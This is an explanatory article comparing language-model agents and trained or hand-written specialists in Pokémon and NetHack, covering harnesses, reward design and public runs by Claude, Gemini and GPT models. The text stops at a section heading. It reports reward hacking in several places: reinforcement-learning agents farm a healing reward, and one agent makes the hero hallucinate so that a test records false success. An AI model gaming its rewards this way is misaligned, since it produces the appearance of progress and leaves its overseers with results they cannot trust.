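# Language-model agents playing video games and the reverse transfer gap

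## How language models and trained specialists come to play the same games

Large language models are programs that learn mainly by predicting text, and companies now sell them as agents that write software with little supervision. People also have them play video games, but the results were oddly poor for a long time. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, but it spent weeks lost in one building in Pokémon Red, a children's game from 1996. To get out, it needed a key card that was lying on the floor. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the episode took just over 50,000 calls to the model.

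Opus 4.5's programming ability, one half of this puzzle, is easy to overstate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a given chance of completing it. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's estimate that the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and at an 80% success rate the horizon drops to 27 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* adds that the model outscored every human candidate on a two-hour exam for engineering applicants, though with a method that makes several attempts and selects among them.

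Those figures are for software tasks. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and seven minutes. This estimate is too rough to rely on, but it helps explain the lost weeks.

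The *reverse transfer gap* is how far a general model falls short of a specialist on a particular game. The phrase is not an established technical term. A specialist is a system built or trained for one game, whether by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward), by search or by hand-written rules. The gap depends on which model and specialist are compared and how performance is measured. A model may trail one specialist and beat another, or get further than a specialist while taking longer.

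Older research on game-playing AI examined whether skill in one game carries over to anything else. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) give a discouraging example in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. Go-Explore, then the best method for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, relied on the game responding identically every time, so it could memorise sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached. Those sequences are useless in a game that rearranges its rooms. Language models start with broad knowledge, and the open question is whether they can use it to play a particular game competently. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, the report of a competition for Pokémon-playing agents, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) stress that a model may have learned the damage formulas and still fail to act on them over many turns when part of the situation is hidden.

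### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text, and in recent versions images, and produces text, so it cannot press a button on its own. A language-model agent is a general-purpose model that other software calls in a loop. In each call, the model reads the state of an environment and returns one or more actions. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies observations, memory, tools and ways to act. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of game tests for language models, likewise treats the agent as a model plus a prompting strategy.

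Each turn begins with an observation, which the harness can pass to the model as a screenshot, a text description, numbers copied from the game's memory, or some mixture. In BALROG, the description might list a wall five steps ahead and another two steps to the left, and for NetHack the harness adds a map drawn in keyboard characters. Claude's harness for Pokémon Red started with the screen image. Its developer, David Hershey of Anthropic, added an overlay to the image and a way to read the game's memory because Claude often misread the pixel art, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.

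The harness then combines the observation with other information the model needs, such as the rules, legal actions, recent history and notes, and calls the model. In early 2025, Claude typically replied with a paragraph of reasoning followed by a button press. In one reply, Claude wrote that a wild Zubat (a bat-like Pokémon) had appeared on the way to a certain map square, and that fleeing would conserve resources. The harness sends the button press to the game and takes a new observation. The model receives nothing between observations, so it doesn't see the character walking or hear him bump into a tree. If a reply names an impossible action, BALROG's harness returns an error message and plays a default move, such as standing still or going north.

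A *step* is one call to the model, and an *action* is one input to the game. One step may send many actions. A later version of Claude's harness let the model queue longer strings of button presses in one call, and a commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* pointed out that step counts from before and after the change are hard to compare. Research papers use the words differently. Karten and colleagues count each output of button presses as one action, which is a step as defined here, while in reinforcement learning a "step" usually means a single action.

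A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same after 50,000 steps of a game as before the first. The only things that carry over from one call to the next are the text and images that the harness supplies again. The amount it can supply is limited by the context window, which is the text and images a model can read in one call. Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.5 with a window of 200,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. BALROG's standard set-up keeps much less, only the last 16 observations.

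When the context window fills, some of its contents must go. One remedy is compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. Anthropic describes two more: clearing old tool results while keeping a record of the calls, and having the model write notes to storage outside the window. All of these lose information. A summary may drop a detail whose importance shows only later, such as a locked door, and notes contain only what the model wrote down, which may be false. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* likens the result to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. By its account, Opus 4.5 could act passably as if it remembered the last 15 minutes. Beyond that it depended on its notes, and one false entry could spoil days of play. An earlier Claude model deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had already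 got through.

Harnesses vary a great deal in how much of the work they do for the model. Some draw a map that fills in as the agent explores. Karten and colleagues released one that includes a route-finding program and separate sub-agents for battle strategy and gym puzzles. They sort harnesses along five dimensions: how the harness represents the game state, its tools, memory and feedback, and any fine-tuning (further training) of the model. They complain that the well-known Pokémon runs used different games, harnesses and criteria, so nobody could tell how much of the result was due to the model.

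### How a specialist learns by reinforcement

A reinforcement-learning specialist also runs in a loop of observation and action, but its network is much smaller than a language model and keeps changing as it plays. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis et al., 2025) describes a compact example. The agent receives the Game Boy screen in grey, shrunk to 72 by 80 pixels, along with the two previous frames. It also receives a small map of the squares the character has visited and a list of numbers: the health and level of each Pokémon in the party, and flags for completed story events. From these inputs, a network of about 2 million parameters computes a probability for each of seven buttons and an estimate of the reward still to come. The program picks a button at random according to those probabilities, holds it for 8 frames and releases it for 16. At 24 frames per decision,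 the simulator runs about 392 decisions a second, more than 150 times the speed of the original console.

Then comes the reward, which is the sum of four terms:

R = R_event + R_nav + R_heal + R_lvl

A completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, earns 2 points. Each map square new to that playthrough earns 0.005, so 400 new squares are worth one event. Healing earns 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, summed over the party. Levels earn half a point each until the party's levels total 22, a reasonable strength for the second gym, and an eighth of a point each after that, to discourage endless fights with wild Pokémon. Setting these values took a good deal of human knowledge about the game.

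Learning happens in batches. Thirty-two copies of the game run side by side for 2,048 decisions each, which gives 65,536 decisions. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then makes a button more likely in situations where pressing it led to more reward than the network had predicted, and less likely where it led to less. To keep any one batch from wrecking the policy, the algorithm compares the new probability of the chosen button with the old one,

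q = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where a is the action and s the observed state, and gives no further credit for pushing q outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. After three passes over the batch, the copies play on with the updated network.

Distant rewards count for less because the discount factor is 0.997 per decision. A reward 1,000 button presses away counts for about 5% of its value (0.997^1000). A thousand presses take under seven minutes at normal speed, but a badge may be hours away, so the designers place small rewards along the route.

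Each copy starts with a budget of 10,240 decisions, gains 2,048 for every completed event, and restarts from the beginning when the budget runs out. The policy therefore plays the same stretch of the game repeatedly. Küttler and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the best methods of this kind still needed "millions or even billions of samples", and they trained their own NetHack agents for a billion steps. Such a policy stores what it learns in its weights, so it needs no notebook, and its training includes no written material about the game.

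### Pokémon and NetHack

Pokémon Red and Blue are two versions of one game, and Emerald (2004) applies the same design to a different region. The player moves a character around an overhead map of towns, roads and caves, catches creatures, and sends a party of up to six of them into turn-based battles. Each of the eight gyms has a leader who gives a badge to anyone who beats them. A player with all eight badges can challenge the Elite Four and the champion, and beating them completes the main story.

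Between gyms, the player goes through dungeons, which are mazes with puzzles in them. Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 got lost, is an office building with many floors, and the Card Key the player needs is in an out-of-the-way part of it. Other puzzles span hours of play. To get through Victory Road, the last cave, the player has to push boulders onto switches using a move called Strength. A warden gives the player Strength in exchange for his gold teeth, which are in the Safari Zone, a park the player may have left long before.

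A player whose whole party faints loses some money but keeps his badges and reappears at the last Pokémon Center he visited. This makes stubbornness a workable strategy, and *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* credits it for the eventual escape from Silph Co. The map never changes, so old walkthroughs still work, and language models were trained on many of them. Researchers call this kind of prior knowledge contamination.

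NetHack, first released in 1987, is less forgiving than Pokémon. The hero has to descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, escape, and get through five final levels. The program generates most of the dungeon anew for each game, so advice can cover how a monster behaves but not which route to take. There are 93 possible actions, from walking to praying, and Küttler and colleagues count over 450 items and 580 monster types, which interact in ways a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. In their example, the water around Medusa's island rusts armour, blanks scrolls, and may hide a kraken that drowns the hero. A can of grease helps with all three, but a cursed can makes the hero's weapon slip out of his hands. On reaching the island, the hero also needs a blindfold or a mirror to survive Medusa's gaze.

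Experts usually win in tens of thousands of turns, but more ordinary wins can take hundreds of thousands. Death is permanent, and the evaluation rules of Küttler and colleagues forbid reloading a saved game. As a rough estimate, if a player makes a fatal mistake at random once every 10,000 turns on average, the chance of surviving 30,000 turns is about 5%. A Pokémon player with a much higher error rate would still finish the game, but would take longer.

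### Differences that a comparison must keep apart

Specialists are trained on the game, while a language model plays *zero-shot* if nobody has trained it on the game for the test. This difference is not clear-cut, because a zero-shot model may already know about the game. Engadget described Claude's play as zero-shot but noted that the model already knew the gym leaders and their order. The harness can also reflect practice. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, people tuned the harnesses used to win Pokémon games through long trial and error, so the developers did some of the learning.

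Both kinds of player also tend to get privileged information, facts that a person at the screen would have to work out or remember. Pleines and colleagues' specialist receives event flags and a record of visited squares, but not the species or moves of its own Pokémon. Karten and colleagues give their agents the party's species, levels and health, but withhold items, moves and the state of puzzles. Claude's harness marked walkable squares and put small text labels on characters and items, but Opus 4.5 still walked past the labeled Card Key for weeks.

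Pokémon battles and NetHack both wait for the player to move, so a slow model loses nothing by pausing unless someone times the game. Opus 4.5 took more than 300 hours for its first 48,854 steps, or at least 22 seconds per step. The simulator described above makes over 8,000 decisions in 22 seconds. In the battle competition of Karten and colleagues, the usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds was too short for language models, so the organisers added a setting with almost unlimited time. Ranking players by hours can therefore give a different order from ranking them by steps.

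A specialist is expensive to train but cheap to run, whereas a language-model agent needs no training for the game but costs money at every step. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens at its release. At that price, a step that reads 100,000 tokens would cost 50 cents, and 50,000 such steps would cost $25,000, before any discount for text the model has already processed. These costs keep samples small. Paglieri and colleagues ran one expensive model only on NetHack to save money. As of late 2025, nobody had run all the leading models through a whole Pokémon game on the same harness, and the developers of the three main projects each had free access to only one company's models.

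## What narrow systems have achieved in Pokémon and NetHack

The Pokémon Red agent described above, with its 2 million parameters and four rewards, played only the start of the game. Pleines and colleagues ended the task at the end of Cerulean City, home of the second gym, about 20% of the way through the game. They also cut the opening errand of fetching a parcel and bringing it back, and gave the agent Squirtle, a water Pokémon that does well against the rock Pokémon of the first gym leader, Brock.

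On this stretch, the agent beat Brock in 99% of test playthroughs and reached Cerulean City in 85%. It beat the city's gym leader, Misty, in 27%, finished a quest for a character called Bill in 11%, and never completed the city. Skilled human players finished the stretch in all 30 of their playthroughs. They needed about 11,200 button presses on average to reach Cerulean City, while the agent needed 25,300, or 18,500 with faster text and no battle animations.

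Bill's quest takes three interactions in a fixed order, and a player who leaves the house partway through has to start again. A version of the agent with a small memory (a network layer that carries information from one decision to the next) finished the quest in 48% of playthroughs, nearly every time it reached the city. This suggests that the main agent struggled partly because it forgot. But each figure averages only five training runs, which varied a lot, and the version with memory did worse against Brock.

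No version reached the third gym. A tree blocks the way, and to remove it the player has to obtain the move Cut, teach it to a suitable Pokémon through the menus, and use it while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires these steps, and none of the rewards encouraged them.

### Rewards and their side effects

Pleines and colleagues tested the rewards by removing or changing them one at a time. Without the reward for new map squares, the agent visited 35 squares on average and achieved nothing. When they made that reward ten times larger, the agent beat Brock in only 4% of playthroughs, because it avoided battles and menus to save its button presses for walking.

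The healing reward was meant to get the agent to use Pokémon Centers. Without it, the agent hardly visited them, so after each defeat it had to walk back from the first town. But agents that started with the plant Pokémon Bulbasaur found a way to collect the reward repeatedly. They fought wild Zubats, which drain health from their opponent, and had Bulbasaur drain it back. The fights could go on almost forever, and all recovered health earned points. These agents healed about 400 times per playthrough, against 13 for the main agent, and never reached Cerulean City. Some agents with the fire Pokémon Charmander fought near the starting town and went home to have the player's mother heal their Pokémon.

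Removing the reward for levels raised the average number of milestones reached from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 7, but the runs varied too much to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. All story events earned the same reward, whether they were optional or essential, and the agent often skipped Misty and went on to the next city.

When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, the discount factor led it to consistently take Charmander, a poor choice against Brock. Charmander's ball was one button press closer than Squirtle's, so the reward for having a Pokémon came slightly sooner. The fight with Brock came more than 3,000 presses later, and discounting shrinks a reward that distant to about one eight-thousandth of its value.

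### The whole game, with some of it scripted

In March 2025, Pleines's co-author David Rubinstein and others announced on the forum Hacker News that their reinforcement-learning system had completed Pokémon Red (*Show HN*, 2025). Their network is still tiny, with about 5 million parameters and a memory that reaches back at most around 1,000 decisions (*RL Algorithm and Policy*, a chapter of their write-up).

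This agent receives more information than the earlier one. Besides the screen, it gets the species, moves and statistics of its Pokémon, the contents of its bag, a number identifying the current map, and the game's list of completed events. The developers explain in *Observations* that their rule was to include only information a human player could find out. However, a human would have to remember it all or look it up in menus, while the agent gets it at every decision.

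The developers also took some of the game out of the agent's hands. In *The Environment*, they list what the software did by script:

- It gave the player unlimited money and threw away ordinary items when the bag was full.
- It taught the moves Surf and Strength to a Pokémon, and used Surf whenever the player had to cross water.
- It solved the boulder puzzles that require Strength.
- It lit dark caves and played the flute that wakes a sleeping Pokémon blocking the road.
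- It blocked the exit from the building where the final battles take place.

At first, scripts also handled Cut, operated the lifts, turned off wild battles and maximized the Pokémon's stats, but the agent later managed without them. Playthroughs began after the parcel errand, as in the earlier work, and with a Pokémon that could learn Cut.

Reinforcement learning has beaten Pokémon Red, but with help from scripts and hand-designed rewards. *Results* reports wins with each script removed individually, but no run stable enough to show a win with all of them off at once. The developers also relied on rewards that encode knowledge of the game, including extra points for particular maps. Without these, according to a commenter in *Show HN* who appears to be one of the developers, the agents wandered around collecting easy rewards and spent too little time in the Rocket Hideout, a base the player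 has to clear. The developers dislike the map rewards but don't see how to drop them while the agent cannot read the game's text, in which characters tell the player where to go next.

Training also departs from a normal playthrough by sharing progress between parallel copies of the game. Whenever one copy completes a required objective, all the others load its saved game and continue from there. The developers call this swarming, and they say in *The Swarm* that months of work had stalled without it because copies in very different parts of the game produced data too varied to learn from. Swarming also makes progress much easier. Suppose each copy has an 11% chance of getting past an obstacle, the rate at which the earlier agent finished Bill's quest. With 32 independent copies, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.89^32, or about 98%. A win reached this way combines stretches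 played by whichever copy succeeded at each objective, so it is weaker evidence of long-horizon coherence than one unbroken game would be.

Training took between seven hours and a week. *Actually Coding the RL System* gives a peak speed of 10,000 decisions per second, so the seven-hour version, which used scripts, took at most about 250 million button presses. At the console's normal speed, that would take roughly 28,000 hours, over a thousand times the 25 hours that the developers say a new player needs. Even so, the agent didn't become good at fighting. A commenter in *Show HN* described it as mashing options and picking moves that do damage, which is usually enough in this game. Battling people requires a different specialized system. The largest network in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon* (2025), with up to 200 million parameters, had an estimated 41 to 58% chance of beating a randomly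 chosen ranked opponent, depending on the version of the game.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The usual task in Küttler and colleagues' NetHack Learning Environment rewards an agent after each action with the change in the game's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language models on this task, points out that a higher score does not always mean a player is closer to winning.

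*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition that the environment's developers and others ran a year after its release. Entrants could train a network or write a program by hand, with separate prizes for each. The organisers allowed all 113 keyboard inputs, up from 23 in the earlier task, and rotated the hero's starting role, so an agent had to play the weak Tourist as well as the strong Valkyrie. In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games. The organisers ranked submissions by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score.

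No entry in the NetHack Challenge won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, almost three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Winning games by humans average 6.98 million points. Hambro and colleagues call 5,300 only just above a beginner's score.

AutoAscend tracks the layout of every level it has visited, the contents of its bag, the age of corpses, and which monsters are peaceful. Its developers wrote routines called *strategies*, each of which takes many actions, and set the conditions under which one strategy interrupts another. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the hero is badly hurt. In a fight, the program scores 34 possible moves, such as hitting or shooting in each of eight directions, and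 plays the highest-scoring one. It eats fresh, safe corpses until full. If it has none, it eats rations when hungry. As a last resort, it prays when fainting, but not within 500 turns of the previous prayer.

According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend cautiously stays on the first level of the dungeon until the hero reaches experience level 8, then goes down quickly. This works fairly well with luck and a strong hero. One Valkyrie in twenty scored over 30,000, and about as many reached the tenth dungeon level, although usually not in the same game. But food runs out on a level the hero has already explored, and about a third of AutoAscend's games ended with the hero unconscious from hunger.

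RAPH, the "neural" system in the comparison, was largely rule-based. Its developers trained a network to fight when a monster was in view, and hand-written code did everything else. This probably explains why *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that symbolic programs led neural methods by a factor of more than four, rather than three.

A team from the company Kakao Brain came closer to pure reinforcement learning. It trained one network for most roles and separate networks for five difficult ones, each for 10 billion actions on a cluster with 16 graphics processors. The team still had to split the keyboard into kinds of action by hand, since the same key can mean different things in different menus. It also designed rewards for specific roles, such as rewarding a Wizard for killing monsters with spells.

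Hambro and colleagues give several reasons why the hand-written programs won. A programmer who has read the NetHack Wiki can write a routine for finding Minetown, a level with shops and a temple. A reinforcement learner has to discover the same routine through thousands of keystrokes that earn little or no reward, then work out which of them mattered. It also had no good way to use the wiki. The learners therefore lost partly because of their method and partly because the rule-based programs started with knowledge that people had supplied.

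The scoring also distorted the contest. Some teams ended games early once they had enough points, or kept weak heroes near the surface, where they were safer. The results therefore measure how well teams could collect a respectable score with a mixed set of heroes more than how close they were to winning NetHack.

### BotHack's win in 2015

A hand-written program had already won the game six years before the challenge. According to NetHackWiki's *Bot* page, the first bot to win was based on BotHack and did so on 25 January 2015. Its programmer, krajj7, kept a log of the work.

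*BotHack*, by krajj7, describes how a NetHack bot improved during 2014. The first simple version, in April, ran around the first level until it starved. By June, the bot could find its way to Minetown but usually died there because it couldn't fight well. In October it completed the whole game, but only in NetHack's debug mode and with equipment far better than a normal hero could expect to have. By late December, it was reaching the castle, deep in the dungeon, fairly regularly without that help.

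The last routine BotHack needed was pudding farming. A black pudding is a monster that a player can split in two, and each half can be split again. According to NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming*, players used to split and kill puddings over and over because the corpses could serve as sacrifices and the puddings dropped items, sometimes enough to fill hundreds of pages. BotHack won unaided once krajj7 had added this routine, about ten months after starting the project. Slightly modified versions won again that June, with a Samurai and a Knight. krajj7 doesn't report how many games the bot lost, so its win rate is unknown, but no entry in the 2021 challenge won a game.

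In Pokémon Red, a network trained with reinforcement learning got through the game with the help of scripts. This history includes no comparable reinforcement learning result in NetHack, where the strong specialists were programs that people wrote rule by rule. The claim that narrow agents beat general ones therefore covers two quite different kinds of agent. When a language model loses to AutoAscend, it loses to a program that encodes a lot of human knowledge about NetHack.

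### Learning from the bots

Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether networks could copy good strategies that reinforcement learning had not discovered by itself. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following at each moment, then trained networks to imitate its games. Their best network's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier fully neural agents when it learned only from recorded games, and 25% higher in the setting where agents also learned by playing. It still fell short of the best hand-written programs, and making the networks larger did not close the gap.

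That was in 2023, and later work gives less information about how far learning has come. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still calls the full game beyond modern reinforcement learning, but its evidence is the 2020 paper by Küttler and colleagues, so the remark shouldn't count as a measurement of 2025 methods.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a different approach, in which Klissarov and colleagues (2024) turned a language model's judgement of what looks like progress in NetHack into a numerical reward and trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on it. One test was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent found that it could kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the hero hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance. Eventually something next to the hero looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.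 The language model's knowledge helped the agent learn, but the agent still exploited a badly written test.

### The price of a specialist, and what breaks it

The hand-written NetHack programs needed no training, but they took a lot of code, often many thousands of lines, and drew on knowledge that players had built up over decades. AutoAscend's developers copied damage calculations from the game's source code and the wiki, and krajj7 adapted monster and item data from earlier bots. The trained Pokémon agents needed far less human knowledge for each decision but much more play. They also took human labour. After their first win, Rubinstein and the others spent over a month searching for better training settings, and they suspect that making the system fast took more effort than making it win.

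Small changes to the game can undo this work. When Pleines and colleagues trained a new agent with the same rewards but with Bulbasaur instead of Squirtle, the share of playthroughs that reached Cerulean City fell from 85% to zero, so the rewards themselves no longer worked. They did not test an already trained agent on a changed game, but suggest doing so with programs that shuffle the game's contents. The developers whose agents completed the full game warn that swarming may keep those agents from generalising. Their network also identifies places by map number, and the same number would refer to a different place in another Pokémon game.

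AutoAscend can handle a new dungeon every time because its rules refer to stairs, monsters and food wherever they appear, but it does much worse when the hero changes. BotHack's winning method depended on farming puddings, which NetHack's developers made pointless in version 3.6.0. Since then, dead puddings have left globs instead of ordinary corpses and items, as NetHackWiki's *Black pudding* explains. The 2021 challenge used version 3.6.6, and as of 2022 Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had ever won that version.

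## Public runs of language models through whole games

AutoAscend played 4,096 games in the final round of the NetHack Challenge, whereas the best-known runs by language models are single playthroughs. Hobbyists and company employees streamed these on the video site Twitch or announced them afterwards. The runs provide plenty of detail but have no control group. The table lists the main ones in order.

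| Date | Model and game | What the harness supplied | Time or steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Pokémon Red | Screen, text from the game's memory, navigation tool | About 35,000 actions to the third gym's area | Stalled |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | Map, walkable squares, helpers for routes and boulders | 813 hours; 406 in a second run | Finished |
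| August 2025 | GPT-5, Pokémon Red | Screen, data from the game's memory, map | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Pokémon Crystal | Fairly little, but including a map | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Finished |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Pokémon Red | Screen with labels, notes | At least 230,000 steps | Stopped in Victory Road |
| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Pokémon Red | Much the same | About 30,000 steps to Victory Road | Stuck there |
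| About March 2026 | Gemini, Pokémon Blue | No map or ready-made helpers | Unreported | Finished |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Pokémon Red | As for Opus 4.6, plus zoom, saved screenshots, longer button strings | Not comparable | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Pokémon FireRed | Screenshots only | Unpublished | Finished |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Portal | Screenshots, coordinates, pauses | 3,336 tool calls, 23 h 43 min | Finished |
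| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, World of Warcraft | Network messages, no picture | 40 minutes | Finished the starting zone |
| October 2026 | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents, Minecraft | A programming library | 27 h 14 min | Finished |

### The first attempts in 2025

David Hershey's stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models of that time could barely make out what was on the game's screen. In front of the table with the three starting Pokémon, they had trouble locating the balls and sometimes took one they hadn't meant to. According to qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, 3.7 Sonnet needed roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

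Poor vision explains only some of what these early models did. In Mt. Moon, a cave near the start, one Claude concluded that it could get out only by letting all its Pokémon faint. Another kept using Dig, a move that takes the player back to the entrance. One wrote a formal letter asking someone to reset the game. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all reached the sticking points sooner than 3.7 Sonnet had, but none got further in the story.

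Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 using a harness built by a developer outside Google. The harness gave Gemini a map that filled in as it explored, and data on which squares it could walk on. Gemini could also call two helpers with ready-made instructions, one for finding routes and one for boulder puzzles. The first run took 106,505 steps and 813 hours, and the developer kept changing the harness during it. A second run, with the harness left unchanged, took 406 hours.

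For comparison, thousands of Twitch viewers once played Pokémon Red by sending button presses to the same game. They finished in about 392 hours, or a little over 16 days. Evidently, a player who keeps going can finish Pokémon even if a large share of the inputs are useless.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a behaviour it calls "panic". When the party's health ran low, the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it had to heal or leave the dungeon at once. Its play got worse, and for stretches it stopped using its route-finding tool. Viewers learned to recognise these episodes. However, people noticed the link by watching, and the alarmed wording may have accompanied the mistakes without causing them, because a party is weakest deep inside a dungeon, where the game is hardest anyway.

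The same report gives an example of prior knowledge doing harm. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for Tea.

GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, about a sixteenth as many as Gemini took in its first run. GPT-5.1 then finished Crystal, a longer game, in 108 hours, roughly three times as long as a person needs. Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish Crystal. These differences are large, but the runs used different harnesses as well as different models.

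After criticism of Gemini's harness, its developer removed parts of it. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue again, this time without the map, the ready-made helpers or the data on walkable squares, though it could still write Python scripts to find routes. The notes on the stream's page are almost the only public record of this run. If they are right, the model did some of the engineering that the developer had done a year earlier.

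### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Pokémon Red

Hershey gave Claude less help than the other developers gave their models, which is why the Claude series attracted much attention as a test of the model itself. Opus 4.5 started in November 2025 and did well in the early game. It recognised doors and important buildings as soon as they came on screen, and it got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

Opus 4.5 then reached the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, where the player has to use Cut on a small tree to get in. It identified Cut as relevant, but walked around the top of the building for about four days, or 8,000 steps, and tried to cut through the roof. Eventually it stopped trying and went to the Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

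The Rocket Hideout has floor tiles with arrows that send the player sliding. At one spot the only way forward was over two arrows to the left, but Opus 4.5 was trying to reach a goal to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times, and viewers counted fewer than five occasions when it seemed to notice the arrows. While searching for the lift, it also mistook a pair of tables and a grey wall for it. It made these mistakes most often when it was close to its goal. Elsewhere it told objects apart without much trouble.

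Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 steps in Silph Co., starting about 29,000 steps into the game. It had come to treat objects on the ground as worthless. It rarely noticed the Card Key and, when it did, often mistook it for an unimportant character. Then, on one trip, it picked up the key for no identifiable reason.

The Safari Zone, which viewers had feared, took Opus 4.5 a fairly orderly 8,000 steps. It searched systematically and found the move Surf, but left the gold teeth on the ground, although it had mentioned earlier that it needed them to get Strength. Much later it realised what was missing, used its notes to go back, and quickly fetched the teeth. This is some of the better evidence for long-horizon coherence in the series, because the model corrected its own planning mistake after a gap far longer than its context window.

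The mansion on Cinnabar Island gave Opus 4.5 much more trouble. Its switches open some barriers and close others, so the player has to remember which barriers are open. Opus 4.5 couldn't connect its switch presses with the changes in the barriers, and it kept writing false conclusions in its notes. It took 112,000 steps to find the key hidden there, and viewers attributed the find to luck. The mansion and Silph Co. together took up about 70% of the 230,000 steps it had taken by the time it was stuck in Victory Road. Hershey reset the game when Opus 4.6 came out.

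Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps, but then got stuck there for months. Better notes probably help explain its early speed. qingze describes Anthropic's comparison of an early Claude model and Opus 4.6 after 14,000 steps each. The early model was stuck in the second town and had accumulated 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and had ten files, sorted into directories, with one file for lessons from its failures.

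### Why the boulders stopped Claude

The usual explanation for the months of failure in Victory Road is that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the boulder switches, which look like circles on the floor. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. This method was slower on the later puzzles, which have more squares, and the model began to write that there might be no switch.

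A viewer who had read a lot of the model's reasoning disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 and probably 4.5 did notice that the tile looked different. Opus 4.6 sometimes suggested that the tile might be a switch, but more often mistook it for an item, which it tended to ignore. When it checked and found that the tile wasn't an item, it dismissed it as decoration. The viewer added that Opus 4.6 seldom considered looking for the right tile before it started pushing, and when it did, it got distracted by a ladder or an unexplored corner.

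At one point the model wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with the next puzzles. It then deleted the note while tidying its files.

The failure therefore had at least three parts:

- Sight: whether the model's description of the screen included the odd tile.
- Memory: whether the description was still available when the next puzzle came up.
- Reasoning: whether the model treated the one odd tile in the room as the obvious place to push a boulder.

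If the viewer is right, vision was weak but often sufficient, and the other two factors caused more of the failures. Nobody reported trying an easy experiment that could have helped settle this, which was to add a permanent sentence to Opus 4.6's notes describing what a switch looks like. If the model had then solved the puzzles, its vision must have been good enough.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, but its run doesn't settle the dispute because both the model and its setup had changed. The model had better vision and saw the switches without help. Hershey had also added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and saving screenshots, and had allowed longer strings of button presses, including repeated presses of A in menus. The longer strings made it quicker to run away from wild Pokémon, so battles took up less of the context window.

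Opus 4.7 was also lucky that it never had a Pokémon that knew Dig. Earlier Claudes used Dig to leave caves when they got confused, and leaving Victory Road resets its boulder puzzles. One viewer thought this might have mattered a lot, but another pointed out that Opus 4.7 had good notes on the puzzles and re-solved them several times without difficulty.

Opus 4.7 was also more willing to give up on something that wasn't working. In Silph Co. it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, left, and worked out its mistake on a later visit. The same habit wasted time in Rock Tunnel, where it had trouble and left to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, although the harness already marked the walkable squares. In Victory Road it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left, even though its notes gave the switch's location. It lost to the final opponents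 at first, then bought healing items and won.

### Fable 5 and the memorised walkthrough

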